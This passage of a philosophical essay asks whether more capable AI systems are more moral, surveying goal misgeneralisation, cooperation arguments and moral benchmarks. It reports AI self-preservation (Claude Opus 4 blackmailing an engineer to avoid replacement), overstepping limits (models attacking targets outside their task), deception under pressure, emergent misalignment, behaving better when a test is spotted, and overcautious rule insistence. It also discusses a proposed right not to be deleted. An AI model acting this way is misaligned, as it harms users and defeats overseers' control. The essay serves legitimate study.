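Dung's inference is weakest in the step from the reward function to the goal. He says only that the reward function *seems* to determine the goal, and he uses a thin notion of a goal, on which having one just means behaving in a certain pattern. But the same behaviour during training can fit several goals. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a program they had rewarded for reaching a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When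 they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end, so it had apparently learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, likewise warns that training can give a system an internal objective different from the one its designers specified. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* accepts only that learned goals may, "to some degree", carry over imperfectly to new environments. Knowing the reward function is therefore not enough for an engineer to know the machine's goal.

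This undermines Dung's inference but not his conclusion. In the altered levels, the program could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it headed for the wrong place. Its skill carried over without the intended goal. This is better evidence than the boat race that skill and goals are independent, because the boat-racing program did exactly what its reward function encouraged.

However, both programs could do only one thing. Dung leaves open whether a machine could learn to solve a wide range of real-world problems whatever its reward function. Nobody has trained a generally capable machine by rewarding it only for making paperclips. Companies first train their most capable models to predict text, mostly written by people, and then add reinforcement learning. Dung acknowledges that his argument may not extend to other kinds of training, and that a machine's final goal would then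 be harder to identify.

If general intelligence requires long exposure to human writing, the machines people build may have a much narrower range of goals than the orthogonality thesis allows. A machine that cared only about grains of sand would be less likely. But machines could still be greedy, vain or vengeful, since people have written at length about those motives.

### Could cooperation teach machines to be good?

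A machine might also acquire good goals after it is built, by having to live with other agents. Sekatskaya compares this to sharks and dolphins, which separately evolved similar streamlined bodies because both had to swim fast. Intelligent beings that need each other may likewise arrive at similar norms, such as a rule against killing members of their own group. Machines could inherit a concern for people from human writing and from their training, or adopt one because it was useful. Sekatskaya claims only that machines could come to have good goals this way, and only where cooperation continues to benefit both sides.

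The formula for the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much depends on that condition. In the standard example, where mutual defection is worth 1 to each player, cooperating is in a player's interest if the chance of another round is at least 0.5. Suppose machines learn to run power stations and chip factories themselves, so that they lose less when relations with people break down. If mutual defection is then worth 2.5 to them, the threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5), or 0.8. If it is worth 3, as much as mutual cooperation, the threshold is 1, and a self-interested machine has no reason to cooperate in any relationship that might end.

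The machines might still need each other, but norms that help them cooperate might not protect anyone else. Members of a price-fixing cartel, for example, keep their promises to one another while overcharging their customers.

Sekatskaya thinks forcing machines to accept human values makes things worse, because a machine that faces deletion unless it agrees has a reason to pretend. She proposes giving advanced machines legal rights, including a right not to be deleted and ownership of the computing resources they need. They would then have less to gain from seizing power, and a reason to help stop any machine that tried. But machines with secure resources might depend less on people and so have less reason to cooperate. She replies that machines would need human society to maintain power grids and supply chains, but this is true only until machines can maintain them themselves.

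Her best argument, which doesn't depend on mutual need, starts from an imagined pill that would make people stop caring about babies and perhaps enjoy killing them. People who love babies would refuse it, even for a large reward. A machine that really cared about people would likewise refuse to delete that concern, however much more efficient it would become. Bostrom uses the same reasoning to explain why a machine would keep a bad goal. The reasoning gives us equally good grounds to expect a kind machine to stay kind and the landlord's machine to go on evicting people, so it doesn't show which of the two we would get by making machines more intelligent.

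## Have more capable AI systems proved morally more competent?

Existing language models differ greatly in capability, so researchers can check whether the more capable ones make better moral judgements and behave better. A model, like a person, can judge well without behaving well. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar says the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, but his research has mostly focused on whether they understand moral reasons, not whether they act on them.

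### Ranking models by capability and by morals

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely various safety tests track general capability. The title refers to passing off a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. They first gave each model a capability score, much as psychologists calculate *g* for people. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, mathematics and common sense, put the tests on the same scale, and found the weighted sum of results on which the models differed most. This score captured about 71% of the variation between models.

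Next they compared the models' order on this score with their order on a moral test, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. This example uses five invented models, with 5 as the best rank.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Recognising wrongs | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
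| Avoiding wrongs | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

For recognising wrongs, the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. For avoiding wrongs, they add up to 36, so ρ is 1 − 216/120, or −0.8. The more capable of these models tend to be better at recognising wrongs but worse at avoiding them.

Models' scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model understands everyday moral norms, correlated with capability at 0.82. The 12 capability tests correlated with each other at 0.675 on average, so ETHICS tracked general ability about as well as another test of general ability would.

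On two tests of conduct, more capable models tended to score worse. MACHIAVELLI puts a model in text adventure games and records how much harm it does and how much power it seeks. Its correlation with capability was −0.50, though the models' scores were close together. The other test measures sycophancy, the tendency to repeat whatever answer the user prefers, and its correlation with capability was −0.67. Ren and colleagues found almost the same correlation (−0.66) in models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants, so that training, which rewards answers people like, probably doesn't explain the result.

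Even the largest of these models was far less capable than today's. The results still count against the simple argument, mentioned by Ren and colleagues, that smarter machines will be more moral because smarter people tend to be more cooperative.

### Marking the reasons

The ETHICS benchmark mostly tests verdicts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) survey 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and argue that researchers rely too heavily on whether a model's verdict matches a supposedly correct one. A model can reach the accepted verdict for a bad reason, and thoughtful people disagree about the right verdict in real dilemmas.

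*MoReBench* (2025) marks the reasoning instead. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each of 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked to show they care. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a second language model checks which ones a response meets. To test whether the criteria favoured one side, other experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference. *MoReBench* therefore largely avoids a fault of Rest's Defining Issues Test, on which people could lose marks for their politics, although philosophers still decide which considerations matter.

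The correlations between *MoReBench* scores and four measures of capability, including tests of mathematics and programming, ranged from −0.245 to 0.216. The largest model did not get the highest regular score in any of the five model families that came in several sizes. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was famous for its results in mathematics and programming competitions, satisfied 27% of the criteria about weighing considerations. In a case about an AI chess tutor, it did not mention that pupils who rely on the tutor may stop thinking for themselves and so play worse in their next tournament.

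This result may not contradict the 0.82 for ETHICS, because the two studies compared very different sets of models. Ren and colleagues included some tiny ones, whereas *MoReBench* compared 14 fairly strong ones. A narrow range of ability lowers the measured correlation among models, as it does among university students. With only 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.2 is also compatible with a true one of about 0.65.

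Another problem is that the judge marked the "thinking" that a model writes before its answer. Makers of open models publish this text, but companies with closed models usually release only a summary, which leaves out points that could have earned marks. Longer texts also have an advantage because they can cover more. When the researchers corrected for length, the largest model came top in four of the five families. *MoReBench* therefore shows that a model can be excellent at mathematics and mediocre at moral reasoning, but it does not show that the two abilities are unrelated.

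*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) addresses the old suspicion that moral tests reward fluent language. It assigned the answers of 13 models to Kohlberg's stages and found that features such as length and sentence complexity did not reliably predict the stage. This is only weak evidence against the suspicion, because eight features are far too many to explain the scores of 13 models. Long sentences are also a poor measure of intelligence.

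### Remembered answers and changed wording

A model trained many times on the story of Heinz and the drug, and on what philosophers say about it, can give a good answer without working anything out. In the *Nature* article *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish producing appropriate answers from producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. They use the term "moral competence" only for the second.

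UAB Reporter (2026) describes proposed tests, some of which would use situations that are unlikely to appear in models' training data. For example, a man might donate sperm so that his infertile son and daughter-in-law can have a baby, who would be the son's biological half-sibling. A model trained on many condemnations of incest might condemn this too, although no relatives have had sex.

Other tests would change one detail at a time. A competent judge should change its verdict when the detail is morally relevant and keep it otherwise. For example, lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are planning her surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference.

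Models' moral answers have often changed with details that should be irrelevant. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether they had to write a brief reply or pick from a list. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes similar inconsistency and examines dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Inconsistency alone does not prove that a model lacks moral judgement, since philosophers also change their verdicts on trolley cases when the order of the cases changes. But a single score may partly measure the effect of a question's wording.

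Most tests also make the task easier by pointing out what matters morally. Kilov and colleagues gave models both ready-made dilemmas and new stories that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. In the 2025 version of their study, the models generally did better than ordinary people on the ready-made dilemmas, but several did worse than people on the new stories, where they had to notice the moral problem themselves.

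Consistency is not enough either, since a model that condemned every lie, including the one about the party, would be perfectly consistent. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) measures consistency by counting how often a model's verdict changes when the options appear in the opposite order. It measures validity partly by checking, on 1,391 posts by people asking for advice, whether the model simply takes the writer's side. Training a model by letting it reward its own moral arguments made it "decisive but pliable", according to the paper's subtitle.

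More capable models may be no better at resisting pressure to change their moral answers. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), nine models answered factual and moral questions and then came under misleading pressure to change their answers. They gave in on 32% of the factual questions they had first got right and 37% of the moral ones. The more capable models gave in less often on factual questions (ρ = −0.78 between capability and giving in), but on moral questions there was almost no correlation (ρ = 0.03).

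This fits the idea that capability improves knowledge more than moral steadiness, but the evidence is thin. On the moral questions, the models agreed with the official answers only 50.3% of the time, about what they would get by guessing. Many of their "right" answers may have been luck, and giving up a lucky answer is not a serious failing. The researchers repeated the analysis with questions on which at least seven of the nine models agreed. This helps, but models can share a mistake. Also, with only nine models, a measured correlation of 0.03 is compatible with true values from about −0.65 to 0.7.

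Presentation also affects how people rate the answers. The philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told UAB Reporter that many people prefer a model's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. Scientific American reports that Christian Terwiesch, who took part in one such comparison, finds it hard to separate the appeal of the advice from the way the model delivers it. A quick, courteous and well-organized answer may seem wiser than it is.

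May doubts that current systems have moral competence, while Lazar thinks they reason better than most of us. The two disagree less than it seems, because Lazar is mainly impressed by the quality of the answers and May wants to know what produces them. Lazar has a good case about the quality, since the models of 2026 discuss a dilemma far better than Delphi did in 2021. Greater general capability surely explains much of that improvement.

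### Honest or merely accurate?

A truthful answer can come from honesty or just from knowing the facts. TruthfulQA, a popular test, asks about common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues found that its scores had a correlation of 0.81 with capability and concluded that the test mainly measures accuracy.

Ren and other researchers then built a test called MASK (2025) to measure honesty separately. They first ask a model neutral questions to establish what it takes to be true, then pressure it to say something else. In one case, GPT-4o plays an assistant to a public relations team connected with the Fyre Festival, a luxury music festival whose organiser went to prison for fraud. When a journalist asks whether customers were scammed, the model answers no, although it answers yes when asked neutrally.

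MASK measures honesty by comparing a model's answer under pressure with its neutral answer, and accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the facts. A model that sincerely states something false therefore counts as honest but inaccurate. The press assistant counted as dishonest because its answer under pressure contradicted its neutral answer, which was correct. Among the roughly 30 models tested, larger ones were more accurate but not more honest.

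The result is evidence about the model's conduct, though it may show obedience more than any wish to deceive. The model had instructions to protect a client, and more capable models are better at following instructions, so one can object that it was only playing a part. But a human press officer who lies on instructions is still lying, and she still misleads the people who read her statement.

### What bad code did to a model's character

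In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 short examples. In each, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing else about right and wrong.

The researchers then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. About 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions were malicious. For instance, it praised the idea of machines enslaving people and gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original model gave almost no such answers. In a second version of the training, the users explained that they needed insecure code for a computer security class, and the model learned to write the same code without turning malicious. The malice on other subjects therefore apparently came from learning to harm unsuspecting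 users rather than from learning to write insecure code.

This bears on Railton's suggestion that a machine's ethics and its general intelligence may be closely entangled. A change in one kind of bad conduct brought others with it, as if the model grouped them together, but the altered model still answered fluently and wrote working programs. Its moral traits were entangled with one another much more than with its intelligence.

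A likely explanation is that the training changed the character the model plays. Lazar describes a theory that a model trained only on internet text can take on a vast number of personas, and that later training makes one of them dominant. Researchers at OpenAI found support for this in 2025. They identified a pattern of internal activity that was associated with morally dubious characters in the training text and was stronger in models that had turned malicious. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

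If this is right, intelligence gives a model detailed knowledge of both decent and nasty characters, and training determines which kind users encounter. The link between a model's conduct in different areas is then useful as well as dangerous, because training it to be honest in one area could improve its conduct in others.

### The conduct of newer models

Some of the newest evidence is discouraging. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a simulated network before its release, with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable model.

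In the same month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

Other comparisons favour the newer model. OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-5 gave deceptive answers in 2.1% of a large sample of conversations resembling ordinary use, compared with 4.8% for its predecessor o3. This is the company's own measurement, but it has the advantage of using conversations that were not designed to elicit deception.

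Targeted training has also worked. In 2025, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research trained o3 to reason about written principles that forbid secretly breaking rules. Covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. Since the model was otherwise much the same, the improvement must have come from teaching it how to behave rather than from greater intelligence.

### Why the comparisons are hard to read

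A more capable model can do more harm with the same inclinations. Suppose that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had both attempted the attack in 40% of runs. If Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, they would have completed attacks in about 29% and 6% of runs, close to the institute's figures. Astra's higher rate would then reflect skill alone. This makes no difference to the people whose systems are attacked, but it matters to whether intelligence makes a model's motives worse. Researchers could answer that question by counting attempts as well as successes.

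Companies give their most capable models the most elaborate safety training, so a correlation between capability and good conduct may reflect only that training. They also hold back models that behave badly, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, so anyone who studies only released models will get too favourable a picture.

The training doesn't always improve conduct, either. Lazar and his colleagues argue that teaching models to obey their own rules has made them insist that users obey rules too, even absurd or unjust ones.

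Finally, models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. In 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's e-mail, where it learned that an engineer was going to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the engineer in 55.1% of cases where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. In the training experiment with o3, the model also became more likely to recognise tests, and the researchers found that this accounted for part of its better behaviour.

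If more capable models are better at spotting tests, their scores will tend to overstate their moral competence. The scores could also understate it. For example, a model that realises a computer network is simulated might attack the network because nobody can get hurt.

To separate these influences, researchers would have to give models of different capability the same safety training, count what they attempt, and observe them in situations they can't distinguish from ordinary work. The evidence on conduct shows that training can make a model of a given capability behave much better or much worse, but without such a study it doesn't show whether greater capability alone would improve or worsen conduct.

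### What people expect of a clever machine

Myers and Everett (2026) asked in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* whether people infer a machine's morals from its intelligence. They ran nine preregistered experiments with 3,895 participants in total.

In one experiment, 353 British adults read that experts had rated the intelligence of either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI as very high or very low. The text defined intelligence in the purely instrumental sense, which implies nothing about what someone wants. Participants then rated Tom's or OmegaAI's moral judgement, such as understanding why people call things wrong, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm.

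High intelligence raised both ratings, for the man and the machine. It raised the judgement rating much more, which is reasonable, since an agent that is better at reaching its goals is probably better at predicting how its actions will affect people. But participants also expected the more intelligent agent to care more.

In another experiment, 362 people rated a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI before and after a breakthrough raised his or its intelligence from very low to superhuman. Ratings of moral motivation rose by 0.84 points on a seven-point scale for Tom and by about 1.75 for OmegaAI. Trust in OmegaAI rose by about two points, while trust in Tom hardly changed. Myers and Everett suggest that people find it easier to imagine a cruel genius than a cruel computer.

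The higher ratings of the machine's motivation may be partly reasonable, because the machine began with very low intelligence. A machine that understands almost nothing can't want to help anyone, so making it intelligent at least makes such a motive possible. One of the three questions about motivation also asked about fairness, including being unbiased, which is partly a skill. A better test would start with a machine of ordinary ability, as two of the earlier pilot experiments did. In those experiments, people still rated the machine as more moral after it became more intelligent, though neither separated judgement from motivation.

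Myers and Everett asked 365 participants directly what would change if a machine became much more intelligent. Participants expected it to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Those who expected a greater increase in its moral motivation expected more trustworthiness and less danger. Expecting better moral judgement had no such reassuring effect once motivation was taken into account.

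Myers and Everett accept that, among the systems now in use, more capable models tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. Inferring kindness from capability may therefore be roughly right for an ordinary chatbot but badly wrong for an equally capable model whose safety training has been removed.
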